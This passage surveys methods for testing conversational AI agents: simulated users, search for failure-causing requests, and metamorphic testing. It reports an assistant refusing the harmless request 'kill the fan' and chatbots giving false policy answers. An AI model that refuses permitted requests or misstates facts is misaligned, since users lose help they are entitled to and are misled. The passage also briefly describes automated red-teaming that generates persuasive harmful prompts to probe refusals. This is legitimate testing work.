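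In one conversation, Ava asked the tourist assistant for a table for two at The Pint Shop on Friday at 7. The assistant rejected the time format, and after Ava corrected it, asked whether the booking was for a restaurant, a hotel or a taxi. It finally said it couldn't find The Pint Shop, even though it had recommended the restaurant. Ava's sarcasm hardly matters, since her request was clear and any customer could have run into the same problem. To find out whether a persona caused a failure, a tester can repeat the conversation with a polite user who has the same goal.

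Unlike Negi and colleagues' strategies, personas stay the same throughout a conversation, even after an approach has failed. They also focus on how the user behaves, so they may leave out requests that are difficult in themselves. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes tangents, impatience and incomplete messages, but also requests for services the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection.

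*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) puts more emphasis on whether the customer achieves something. The simulated users want to find information, carry out an action, do one after the other, compare options, or solve a problem. Each has one of five styles, from friendly to skeptical, and gives up after 2 to 8 turns. In one scenario, the user asks which option has the highest score and then says, "Apply it to my project." The agent answers the question correctly but then only explains where to find the setting, a failure that a test of the first answer alone would miss.

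In a run of 108 such scenarios on a commercial agent, the simulated users achieved their goal in 77% of conversations, and 70% passed overall. That was the best of nine runs on the same day. The other eight had pass rates between 57% and 69%, so a single run is a poor basis for deciding whether a release is ready. Maiorano sorted the failures into ten categories. In the two largest, the agent pursued a different goal from the user's (31%) or gave a generic answer instead of one suited to the request (24%).

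One of the ten categories, accounting for 9% of the failures, is a fault in the test itself, where the simulated user acted out of character. An early setting for impatient users made them give up artificially in 52% of cases, and Maiorano had to adjust it. The study did not compare its simulated users with real ones.

### When the simulated user is at fault

Simulated users can make an agent look worse or better than it is. If a simulated user gives the wrong surname and the agent rightly refuses to discuss the booking, the agent may fail the test. Anyone who reads the conversation will notice the mistake. But if a simulated user is so helpful that the agent never faces any difficulty, the agent passes and probably nobody reads the conversation. Errors that make the conversation too easy are therefore more dangerous for a tester looking for faults.

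Simulated users can be too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study on 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

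| Measure | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate (Zhou and colleagues) | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Polite messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 15.3% | 49.0% with GPT-4o |
| Short messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 29.0% | 1.0% with GPT-4o |
| Polite messages (Seshadri and colleagues) | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| Failures caused by the agent alone (Seshadri and colleagues) | 24.5% | 48.9% |

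The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models simulating the user than it did with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

The bias also varies with the task and the customer. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent never succeeded with simulated users on the hardest tasks, but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of this gap may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs, and some tasks with no successes were probably just unlucky. A difference between groups of people is harder to explain this way. The agent succeeded with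 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and simulation predicted the second group's results less accurately. A test suite with one standard simulated user would miss that difference.

Studies also disagree about how often human users cause failures. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62.2% of a sample of failed conversations with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which used the newer τ²-bench, attributed 21% of failures to the user when the user was a person, and between 29% and 94% when it was one of several simulators. The tasks, agents and methods of assigning blame differed, so neither human figure is a safe target for a simulator to match.

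Simulated users also reveal too much. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) ran the same agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the user broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated user opened a call with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number, so the conversation never tested whether the agent would ask who was calling. Giving information early barely changed success rates, so a tester who looks only at the final score won't notice it.

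A simulated user can even give away the answer. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests whether agents keep up with customers who revise their requests. Agents normally scored lower after such revisions, but the gap disappeared when the user restated the complete final request near the end. The customer in the airline test would give away the answer in the same way by following "Forget it, then" with "I mean, keep my booking."

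Invented facts are easier to spot if the tester can inspect the records. In a phone-support task from Jain and Sandhu's study, the simulated user claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did. Another simulated user said a picture message had been sent, although no check had shown this. An agent that believes these claims may stop looking for the problem.

The agent's success rate falls most when the simulated user abandons its goal. Jain and Sandhu found this in only 134 of 2,618 conversations, but it lowered the success rate by about 52 percentage points on average. Simulated users can also be too persistent. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the usual instructions fix the user's willingness to pursue the goal, so the simulation cannot show how many customers would have left.

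### Checking a simulator before trusting it

Telling the model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote such a prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated users' habits moved closer to people's, but an overall score for similarity to real users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had more success asking simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups the simulations had represented worst. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), most models trained to imitate users sound natural but tend not to cover the whole task, while general models given a prompt tend to cover it but sound unnatural.

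A tester therefore needs to check the simulator separately from the agent, and can do so in four steps:

1. Two people read a sample of conversations and mark each user message as correct, harmlessly wrong, or wrong enough to prevent a good agent from succeeding. The makers of *τ²-Bench* found serious errors in 13% of airline conversations and 6% of telecom ones. For the simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge*, the figure was only 4 in 194. If the readers find none in 50 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.
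2. Software checks every conversation for the same errors. *ARGUS* (2026) has a checklist under which a user fails for inventing an order number but passes for saying "I don't know." *EVA-Bench* (2026) looks for users who hang up in the same turn as they give vital information, or who repeat requests the agent has already fulfilled. The tester should set the spoiled conversations aside and repeat them, but also count them, because a rising number may mean that the agent is confusing its users.
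3. The tester runs the same tests again with an unchanged agent, and then with a different model as the user. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, changing the user's model moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. An apparent improvement of five points between two versions of an agent would mean little if the simulator had changed as well.
4. People carry out a small selection of the tasks, including easy and hard ones from each area. The tester then compares which tasks fail and why. As Zhou and colleagues note, agreement among several simulators can't replace this check, since they may share the same habits.

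The checks used to evaluate simulated users can miss faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving simulated users ten faults, such as changing the goal, stopping early and approving broken work. None of four existing sets of measures detected more than six, and some overall scores were higher for users who accepted broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they designed those measures with the ten faults in mind. A company can run a small version of this experiment by telling its simulated user to accept any refund figure, then seeing whether its checks detect the fault.

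## Searching for the requests and wordings that cause failures

An agent can fail on a request only because of how it is worded. For instance, the airline agent that Guichard and colleagues tested missed most cancellation requests that used informal synonyms. To search for such requests automatically, a tester first needs to describe them in a form that software can vary.

### Requests as combinations of features

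*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a request by three groups of features. Content features cover what the user wants, such as a type of food or a minimum rating. Style features include politeness and slang. Perturbation features include typing errors, missing words, fillers like "um", and similar-sounding words that speech recognition confuses.

An invented assistant that finds restaurants might have these features:

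| Feature | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cuisine | Thai, Italian, Indian, Mexican | 4 |
| Minimum rating | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 |
| Price | Cheap, mid-priced, expensive | 3 |
| Style | Plain, polite, slangy | 3 |
| Disturbance | None, fillers, missing words, sound-alike words | 4 |

This gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 576 combinations. At five seconds per test, trying them all takes 48 minutes. Three more features with five values each would raise the total to 72,000 combinations and the time to 100 hours. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features with five values each have more than 390,000 combinations, which would take over 20 days to test. Their own tests of navigation assistants used 13 features with 11,664,000 possible combinations, which would take almost two years at the same speed. Each combination would still be tested with only one of its many possible wordings.

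### Four ways to spend a limited budget

The simplest method is random sampling, which picks a value for each feature by chance. It needs no score and no results from earlier tests, so all the tests can run at the same time. But if the assistant fails only on slangy requests with missing words, just one random test in twelve will have both features, however many failures the tester has already seen.

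Another method makes sure that every pair of feature values appears in at least one test. With two cuisines, two styles and two disturbances, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover all 12 pairs:

| Test | Cuisine | Style | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thai | Plain | None |
| 2 | Thai | Slangy | Missing words |
| 3 | Italian | Plain | Missing words |
| 4 | Italian | Slangy | None |

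For the full restaurant example, 16 well-chosen tests cover every pair. With so few tests, the method is a good first check of a new agent and is practical to repeat after every change.

Testing pairs of values catches many faults in ordinary software. In a web server studied by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), about 40% of failures depended on a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30% on two values together. Almost 90% depended on three or fewer. Because some failures need more than two values, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that pairs are not enough, and recommends covering combinations of four to six values where strong assurance matters. The four tests above would miss a failure that needs Italian food, slang and a missing word together. A language model may also interpret one slangy sentence correctly and the next incorrectly, so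 one test per pair is weaker evidence than it would be for a web server.

ASTRAL (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) generates prompts to test whether language models refuse harmful requests. It produced three prompts for each of the 420 combinations of 14 topics, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques. On five of the seven models tested, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions found more than twice as many unsafe replies as the same number of prompts from an existing dataset. But ASTRAL's generator also had examples of prompts that had already produced unsafe replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of even coverage.

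A tester who has thousands of customer questions but can check only a few hundred replies may prefer questions unlike those already tried. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) draw some candidates from the pool, measure how far each one is from the most similar test already run, and run the candidate with the greatest distance. They then repeat the process. Lin and colleagues use a similar rule to choose statements in AdaT².

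Yoon and colleagues tried the method on 46 tasks, including arithmetic and text classification. They scored each ordering of the tests from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared, and random order scored about 50. Their best version, which measured similarity by how well two texts compress together, beat random order by an average of only 3.6 points across all the tasks. Its lead was 34 points on a task about following directions, but it did worse than random on 17 tasks, in one case by 14 points.

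The results depend heavily on the distance measure. A version that compared the meaning of the texts scored 26 on an object-counting task, where random order scored 51. A tester should therefore try a measure on questions with known results before relying on it.

Evolutionary search starts with random requests, keeps those that received the worst replies, and recombines their features into new requests that may get even worse replies. It needs a graded score for each reply, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which of the passing requests came close to failing.

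### How STELLAR searches

STELLAR applies evolutionary search to single requests, leaving out strategies that unfold over several turns. For a navigation assistant, it works as follows:

1. **Encoding.** The program draws 20 random combinations of features and converts them into numbers. Ordered values become fractions, so in the list 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, a rating of 4 becomes 0.25. Cuisines only get a label, because Thai food does not lie between Indian and Italian in the way that 4 lies between 3.5 and 4.5. Rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a type of food in a request for a car repair shop.
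2. **Writing the message.** A language model receives the features, ten example messages and a limit of 12 words. For a polite request, it might write "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". Two experts who reviewed 50 of its messages judged 93.5% valid on average.
3. **Scoring the reply.** The program calculates two scores, called fitness scores, from 0 to 1. One compares the best place the assistant found with what the user asked for. The other comes from an LLM judge, which rates the reply's relevance, brevity and suggestion of a next step, with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The test fails if either score is below 0.75.
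4. **Selection.** The program draws a few requests at random and makes the one with the worst reply a parent. It repeats this to find more parents.
5. **Crossover and mutation.** Two parents exchange some of their features. The program then changes each feature with a probability of 7%, which comes to about one change per request.
6. **Survival.** The program removes messages that are too similar and keeps the requests with the worst scores for the next round. Because there are two scores, it ranks one request ahead of another if it did worse on at least one score and no better on the other.

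The process repeats until the time runs out, and the program reports every failure it found along the way.

The scoring is strict about style. If the judge's three levels count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a relevant reply that is slightly wordy and suggests no next step scores 0.55 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.70 and fails. The search will target such replies as much as wrong ones, and also any good replies that the judge marks down by mistake.

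### One generation by hand

This example uses four requests to the invented restaurant assistant. For simplicity, it has one score, the share of the three conditions (cuisine, rating and price) that the suggested restaurant meets.

| Request | Style and disturbance | Message | Restaurant suggested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polite, none | "Could you please find cheap Thai food, 4 stars or more?" | Meets all conditions | 1.00 |
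| 2 | Slangy, none | "Hook me up with mid-priced Italian, 4.5 stars or more." | Rating too low | 0.67 |
| 3 | Plain, missing words | "Find cheap Indian, 3.5 stars more." | Too expensive | 0.67 |
| 4 | Plain, fillers | "Um, find expensive Thai food, er, 5 stars." | Meets all conditions | 1.00 |

For the first parent, the program happens to draw requests 1 and 2 and picks request 2, which has the lower score. For the second parent, it draws requests 3 and 4 and picks request 3.

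Crossover swaps the parents' disturbances. Request 5 has the content and slang of request 2, but with words missing: "Hook me up mid-priced Italian, 4.5 stars more." Request 6 has the content of request 3, with no words missing. Mutation then raises its minimum rating from 3.5 to 4, giving "Find cheap Indian food, 4 stars or more."

The assistant answers request 6 correctly, for a score of 1.00. For request 5, it suggests a cheap Italian restaurant with 4 stars, which gets the rating and the price wrong and scores 0.33. The program keeps the four lowest-scoring requests of the six. These are requests 5, 2 and 3, plus one picked at random from the three that scored 1.00. Request 5 will probably become a parent in the next round, which would produce more slangy requests with missing words.

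### What STELLAR found

Sorokin and colleagues tested STELLAR on six language models that should refuse harmful requests, and on two assistants that find places for drivers. One assistant used public data from Yelp, and the other was an industrial system from BMW, where three of the four researchers work. They compared STELLAR with random sampling, with tests that covered combinations of four feature values, and, for the harmful requests only, with ASTRAL.

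Given equal time, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods, and up to 4.3 times as many. ASTRAL did better than random sampling and the four-way tests on only two of the six models. This supports the suspicion that ASTRAL's earlier success was not mainly due to its even coverage.

The researchers sorted the failures of BMW's navigation assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert who had tested such systems for seven years. Earlier testing had never found two of the types. In one, a disturbance in the message made the assistant misread a name and give replies such as "I could not find ae supermarket." In the other, the assistant gave the driver internal technical information, such as "You should apply the filter 'payment:card'".

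STELLAR found 83% of the misread names and 60% of the technical messages. The simpler methods found the rest, so they also discovered both new types. The features that all the methods shared, such as missing words, may have contributed as much to these discoveries as the evolutionary search.

The researchers' follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026), found a smaller advantage for STELLAR on BMW's navigation assistant. In two hours, STELLAR found an average of 196 failures, 1.6 times the 125 found by random sampling. The researchers also tested two assistants that control windows, lights and heating. On BMW's version, guided search did significantly better than the unguided methods with only one of three models. On an open-source version, the four-way tests found more failures than random sampling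 with all three models, possibly because a single request can name up to three settings.

### Many variants of one failure

Evolutionary search keeps generating variations of requests that have already caused failures. In the restaurant example, it could produce a hundred slangy requests with missing words that all fail for the same reason, without finding a fault involving Mexican food.

STELLAR-D, the version introduced in the follow-up, keeps an archive of failures that differ enough from one another. It adds a score that rewards requests that differ from those in the archive, and regularly replaces some of the least useful requests with random new ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several random candidates for each replacement and inserts the one furthest from the archive.

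To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures from all the methods into clusters. They then drew equally large samples of each method's failures and counted how many clusters each sample reached. These are the results for the Yelp-based assistant running on GPT-5:

| Method | Failures found in two hours | Clusters reached by equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 209 | 81% |
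| STELLAR-D | 128 | 85% |
| STELLAR-DS | 116 | 88% |
| Four-way combinations | 49 | 87% |
| Random sampling | 56 | 88% |

STELLAR-DS matched the variety of random sampling and found about twice as many failures. Compared with plain STELLAR, though, it found almost 50% fewer failures for a gain of seven percentage points in variety. Comparing equal-sized samples of failures also leaves out the benefit of finding more of them. The original study compared all the failures found. On the Yelp-based assistant with a GPT-5 model, STELLAR covered 96% of the clusters and random sampling covered 87%.

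A tester can also leave the search unchanged and cluster the failures afterwards. For BMW's car-control assistant, an expert reviewed 20 tests from each cluster and merged the clusters into six types of failure. One of the rarer types was unjustified refusal. For example, when a driver's request ended with "kill the fan", the assistant replied, "I'm sorry, I cannot answer that." Someone reading hundreds of failures in the order they occurred could easily stop before reaching a refusal like this.

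It makes sense to keep a few examples from each cluster, because repeated mistakes can reveal a pattern that a developer can correct in the prompt. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that classified two companies as buildings because their descriptions mentioned locations. If the developer had seen only one of these mistakes, it could have been an accident.

The best method also depends on how often the agent fails. Some small models failed on more than 90% of the navigation requests in the researchers' trial runs. Random sampling is enough to find faults in such an agent, and the developers should fix those before running a search. Once failures are rare, plain STELLAR is better for collecting as many as possible, and STELLAR-DS is better for finding different kinds.

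### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

STELLAR found 209 failures and random sampling found 56 when both tested the same assistant, with the same model, for the same amount of time. Like the results from simulated drivers in Negi and colleagues' study, these counts don't estimate how often real drivers would have a problem.

Suppose 1% of real requests to the restaurant assistant are slangy and have missing words, and half of these fail. Of all other requests, 2% fail. The assistant then fails on 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.5%, of customers' requests. If an evolutionary search devotes 60% of its tests to slangy requests with missing words, the same assistant will fail on 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 2%, or about 31%, of the tests.

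Random sampling from a feature list has the same problem, because it gives rare and common values equal weight. To estimate the failure rate for customers, the tester needs a random sample of real requests. Before launch, the tester can instead sample each combination of features as often as customers are likely to use it.

Failure counts are also an unreliable way to check whether a repair worked. With GPT-4o on the Yelp-based assistant, STELLAR found an average of 47 failures per run, with a standard deviation of 24, so a drop from 60 to 40 after a repair could easily be chance. A more direct check is to send each saved failing request to the repaired agent several times, then search again for failures the repair may have introduced.

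## Finding factual errors by comparing answers to related questions

A search such as STELLAR's can send an agent thousands of requests overnight, but it needs a way to score the replies. A program can check whether a suggested restaurant serves Thai food. Checking the answer to "What do I get back if I cancel?" is harder, because somebody has to look up the correct answer for each booking. Testers rarely have these answers. Masserini notes that conversational agents seldom come with formal requirements linking conversations to what the software should do.

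Metamorphic testing avoids the need for an answer key by asking related questions and comparing the replies. It relies on metamorphic relations, which are rules for how the answer should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. Here are two for the invented airline:

- "What would I get back if I cancelled QX41?" and "How much will you refund if I cancel QX41?" must get the same amount.
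- "Is QX41 refundable?" and "Is QX41 non-refundable?" must get opposite answers.

If the agent promises a $240 refund in reply to one wording of a question and no refund in reply to the other, at least one reply is factually wrong. The tester can tell this without knowing the refund rule. Someone still has to find out which reply is wrong, but only for the pairs that conflict. Replies that agree may still both be wrong.

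Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 1998 for numerical programs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 37 and 143 degrees. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey Chen co-authored, covers 93 studies up to April 2026. In one of these studies, small changes such as typing errors and synonyms made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash reverse their yes-or-no answers, in some settings more than 30% of the time.

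Answers to differently worded versions of a question can conflict even when the wording has no effect. Suppose an agent answers "no refund" 90% of the time and "$240" the other 10%, however the customer asks. Two replies to the same question will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The conflict still reveals a factual error, since the two answers can't both be right. But to find out whether the wording caused it, a tester has to send each version several times and compare how often each answer appears.

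### Rearranging a conversation

*MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent keeps track of a conversation, which rewording one question doesn't do. It changes the order and number of the questions but not their wording. It shuffles the questions, drops 30% of them or repeats 20%, and also combines shuffling with either dropping or repeating.

Suppose the original conversation has three questions:

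1. "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" (Mary Shelley)
2. "When was she born?" (1797)
3. "When did *Frankenstein* come out?" (1818)

The correct reply to question 2 depends on what comes before it:

| Change | New order | Does the agent know who "she" is? | Correct reply to "When was she born?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 3, 1, 2 | Yes | 1797 |
| Repeat question 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | Yes, both times | 1797, both times |
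| Drop question 1 | 2, 3 | No | A question about who the user means, or "I don't know" |

The software therefore has to decide whether each question still has the context it needs. It makes three checks, and passing one is enough:

- **The question itself.** The software looks for pronouns that refer to something outside the sentence. Questions of one or two words can't pass this check.
- **The earlier turns.** A language model turns the original conversation into a graph of people, things and the relations between them. A question passes if everything it depends on has already come up in the changed conversation.
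- **The background material.** The conversations in the experiments are about a short text that the agent receives at the start. A question also passes if the text makes clear who "she" is.

The reply should match the original answer when the context is present and differ from it when the context is missing. The software also checks that the agent's replies with the context agree with one another and differ from its replies without it. It treats two replies as the same if they score at least 0.6 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

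Some cases have no clear answer. If the shuffled order is 3, 2, 1, the user asks when *Frankenstein* came out and then "When was she born?" Nobody has mentioned Mary Shelley, so without a background text the software would count "1797" as a fault, though many people would assume the user meant the author.

### What MORTAR found

Guo and colleagues started with 500 conversations from CoQA, a dataset in which one person asks another about a text. Their software could process 403 of them. For most of the others, the language model failed to produce a graph in the required format. They tested six dialogue systems built on small open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and three sizes of Qwen2. For comparison, they used METAL, a single-turn method that swaps in synonyms, adds random words, introduces typing errors or replaces letters with look-alike characters.

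| | MORTAR | METAL |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | 2,015 | 2,000 |
| Checks per system | 36,908 | 14,665 |
| Checks that reported a fault | 62.0% | 61.2% |
| Average faults reported per system | 22,893 | 8,970 |
| Sampled reports that people confirmed | 70.5% | 45.5% |

The paper's main result is that MORTAR reveals over 150% more bugs than METAL. This is mainly because MORTAR made about 150% more checks; the share of checks that reported a fault was almost the same for both. MORTAR checked nearly every question in its conversations at least once, while METAL made fewer than one check for every two questions.

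The difference in precision is better evidence for the method. Two of the researchers read 100 reports from each tool and found a gap of 25 percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance alone. METAL often spoiled the questions it changed. In one biology conversation, it inserted a random word that turned "What is a gene?" into "What is Pear a gene?", and the system explained the genes of fruit.

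About three in ten of MORTAR's reports were still false alarms. Some came from the similarity measure, which can rate "Yes they did" as different from the expected "Yes". Others came from very short questions. In one conversation, "How?" originally followed "When did Kyle die?" After shuffling, it followed "Did the movie break any records?" The context check passed because the question about Kyle still came earlier in the conversation, but "How?" no longer referred to his death.

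On average, 76% of the reports involved questions that the system had already answered wrongly in the original conversation. The figure was 87% for the weakest system and 53% for Gemma, the most accurate. Rearranging conversations therefore seems more useful for an agent that already passes most ordinary tests.

The experiment provides little evidence about lost context because only 178 of the 30,869 questions lacked the context they needed. For the rest, the background text usually supplied the missing information. On average, about 8 of the 178 replies matched the original answer when they should have differed. When the software instead compared each system's own replies with and without context, 108 of 151 questions had at least one pair that was too similar. Some of these pairs may be harmless, for instance if the system answered "Unknown" both times.

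MORTAR also relies on an answer key more than its purpose suggests. About 80% of its reports came from comparing replies with CoQA's reference answers, which a tester with newly generated questions wouldn't have. The rest came from comparing the system's replies with one another. A tester without a key could also compare new replies with the agent's reply in the original conversation, but would then miss any error that the agent repeats.

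### Deriving new questions from stored facts

If a company has reliable records, software can derive the answers to new questions from them. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for testing language models on general knowledge. It uses about 1.6 million facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each fact links two things by a relation, as in "Kyoto is located in Japan". A logic program then combines these facts to produce new ones.

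One of its rules applies to relations that carry over from one fact to the next. The paper's example starts with the novelist Haruki Murakami:

$$\frac{\text{located in}(\text{Murakami}, \text{Kyoto}) \qquad \text{located in}(\text{Kyoto}, \text{Japan})}{\text{located in}(\text{Murakami}, \text{Japan})}$$

The facts above the line imply the one below it. A template turns the new fact into the question "Is it true that Haruki Murakami is located in Japan?", with the expected answer yes. Another template produces the opposite question, "Is it impossible for Haruki Murakami to be located in Japan?", with the expected answer no. If Murakami moved to Boston and nobody updated the database, both expected answers would be wrong.

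Other rules negate a fact or reverse it. An example of reversal is that if Richard Brautigan influenced Murakami, then Murakami was influenced by Brautigan. The program can also chain rules, for instance to find two people who served in the same war.

An airline could apply the same idea to its own data. A program can combine "QX41 is a basic fare" with "nobody can change the date of a basic fare" to derive that the date of QX41 cannot change. It can then generate a question like "Can I move QX41 to Friday?" for every basic fare in a test database, along with the correct answer.

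A yes-or-no answer can be right by luck, so Li and colleagues also asked each model to list the facts behind its answer. One question was whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. Both served in the First World War, and Llama 2 7B correctly answered yes. But it wrote that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and had fought in Chechnya and Ukraine.

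To detect such errors, the software compares the people, places and other things in the model's explanation with those in the stored facts. It divides the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|\text{explanation} \cap \text{stored facts}|}{|\text{explanation} \cup \text{stored facts}|}$$

The software does the same for the relations. If either result is below 0.8, it reports a hallucination, the usual term for a fluent but false statement by a language model. This measure can flag a good explanation. Suppose the stored facts mention only Murakami, Kyoto and Japan, and the model correctly adds that Kyoto is on the island of Honshu. The similarity falls to 3/4, or 0.75, so the software reports a hallucination.

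With 7,200 questions, the software reported hallucinations in 24.7% of GPT-4's answers, 42.1% of GPT-3.5's and up to 59.8% for the other four models. It counted "I don't know" as correct. The models were released in 2023 and answered from memory, so these figures don't indicate how often a current agent with access to records would hallucinate.

Later researchers have kept the idea of deriving answers but changed the questions. According to Zheng and colleagues, a successor to Drowzee adds rules about time, which had been a weak point of the original models, and generates questions with exact time limits. Another tool, CQ²A, extracts facts from a given text and has a language model write the questions, which sound more natural than those built from templates. It then filters out questions likely to cause false alarms.

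### Checking an answer against reworded versions of itself

Without a database of facts, a tester can look for signs that a model doesn't stand by its own answer. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier tool, sends the same question several times and measures how well the later answers support the first. This works poorly when the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, tried to solve this problem with a tool called MetaQA:

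1. The model gives a short answer to a question.
2. It writes several versions of the answer with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning.
3. In separate requests, it judges whether each version is true, and may reply that it is not sure.
4. The program gives 1 point for each verdict that conflicts with the original answer, 0 for each that agrees and 0.5 for each "not sure". The average is the hallucination score.

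In one test, a model repeated the myth that humans use about 10% of their brains. Four of the versions show how the scoring works:

| Version | Intended meaning | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans use approximately 10% of their brain capacity | Same | False | 1 |
| Humans make use of around 10% of their brains | Same | False | 1 |
| Humans typically use more than 10% of their brains | Opposite | True | 1 |
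| 90% of their brains are typically unused by humans | Opposite | False | 0 |

The average is 0.75, which was also the score for the full set of versions. MetaQA flags any answer that scores at least 0.5, so it caught the myth. SelfCheckGPT gave the answer only 0.2 because most of the repeated answers contained the same myth.

The last row shows how a faulty rewording can hide an error. The model was supposed to write the opposite of its answer, but "90% unused" means the same thing. The model then correctly judged that statement false, and the program counted the verdict as support for the myth.

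Yang and colleagues compared the tools on 1,582 questions about common misconceptions, connected facts and current knowledge. Even these questions lacked a reliable answer key, so the researchers had to add or correct answers for 238 of the 817 questions about misconceptions.

| Average result with GPT-4o | MetaQA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers that were false | 69.9% | 62.5% |
| False answers that the tool flagged | 50.4% | 30.6% |

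MetaQA also did better with GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The cut-off of 0.5 may have put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage, because it gives repeated mistakes low scores. But MetaQA still did better on a combined measure of the two results at cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.7.

If 200 of 1,000 answers were false, MetaQA would flag 144 answers at the rates for GPT-4o, of which 101 would be false and 43 correct. Of the 856 answers it didn't flag, 99 would still be false, or about 12%, compared with 20% before checking. The check would use about 15 times as much text as answering the questions once.

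The test has to change slightly for a customer-service agent, because a language model with no access to the booking can't judge whether QX41 is refundable. The tester should put each reworded statement to the agent itself in a fresh session, where it can look up the booking but can't copy its earlier reply.

### When agreement is misleading

Matching answers are evidence of truth only if wrong answers tend to vary. Variation is plausible when a model invents a detail, because nothing in particular would make it invent the same one next time. It is much less plausible when the error has a stable cause, such as an outdated refund page or a mistake in the agent's prompt. If Air Canada's chatbot gave its false bereavement rule in reply to every wording of the question, comparing its answers would not have revealed the error. Zheng and colleagues describe such consistent hallucinations as a fundamental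 limitation of tests that compare meanings.

Asking in more varied ways helps somewhat. The survey describes DrHall, a tool that makes a model reason step by step, answer in several languages or use outside information, and then takes a vote among the answers. Outside information can correct an error that the model would otherwise repeat. The other methods may still lead to the same wrong answer, and the vote will then make it look more certain. For rules that matter, the tester must also check the reply against a source document.

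The opposite problem is a change that alters the correct answer without the tester noticing. A rewording tool might replace "What would I get back?" with "What credit would I get?", which could refer to a voucher instead of money. The correct answer can also change if the tester hasn't frozen the test clock and the 24-hour refund limit passes between the two questions.

Before running thousands of comparisons, a tester can try each relation on a few dozen questions with known answers. If a relation flags a pair of correct replies, the problem is in either how the question was changed or how the replies were compared. Comparing only the relevant fact also helps. A program that extracts the refund amount from each reply will treat "$240" and "You'd get the full $240 back" as the same.

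Language models can suggest relations, but people need to review the suggestions. In an early study covered by the survey, ChatGPT proposed relations for nine software systems, and many of the relations were vague or wrong. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking suggestions against specifications and existing tests, or having several models criticise them. They also note that a relation misses failures if it requires too little and causes false alarms if it requires too much.

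### Comparing what agents do

Most studies in the survey test single replies, but some newer tools apply metamorphic relations to whole conversations and actions. Sensei combines a simulated user with a language for writing relations that span several turns. ReliabilityBench compares the final state of the agent's environment instead of the wording of its replies. Under such a relation, two differently worded requests to cancel booking QX41 must both leave that booking cancelled and everything else unchanged.

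AgentAssay, another tool in the survey, allows for random variation by reporting results as pass, fail or inconclusive. If an agent cancels the right booking in all ten runs with one wording and nine of ten with another, the tester has too little evidence to say that the wording matters. The failed run still needs attention, since a customer would have lost a flight or kept one they wanted to cancel.

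*AdaT²* also changes test cases systematically, but its expected behaviour comes from rules that the agent has stated. The following relations for the invented airline rely on comparing the results of two runs:

| Change between the two runs | What should happen | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the refund again after three unrelated questions | The amount stays the same | The ticket passes the 24-hour limit in between |
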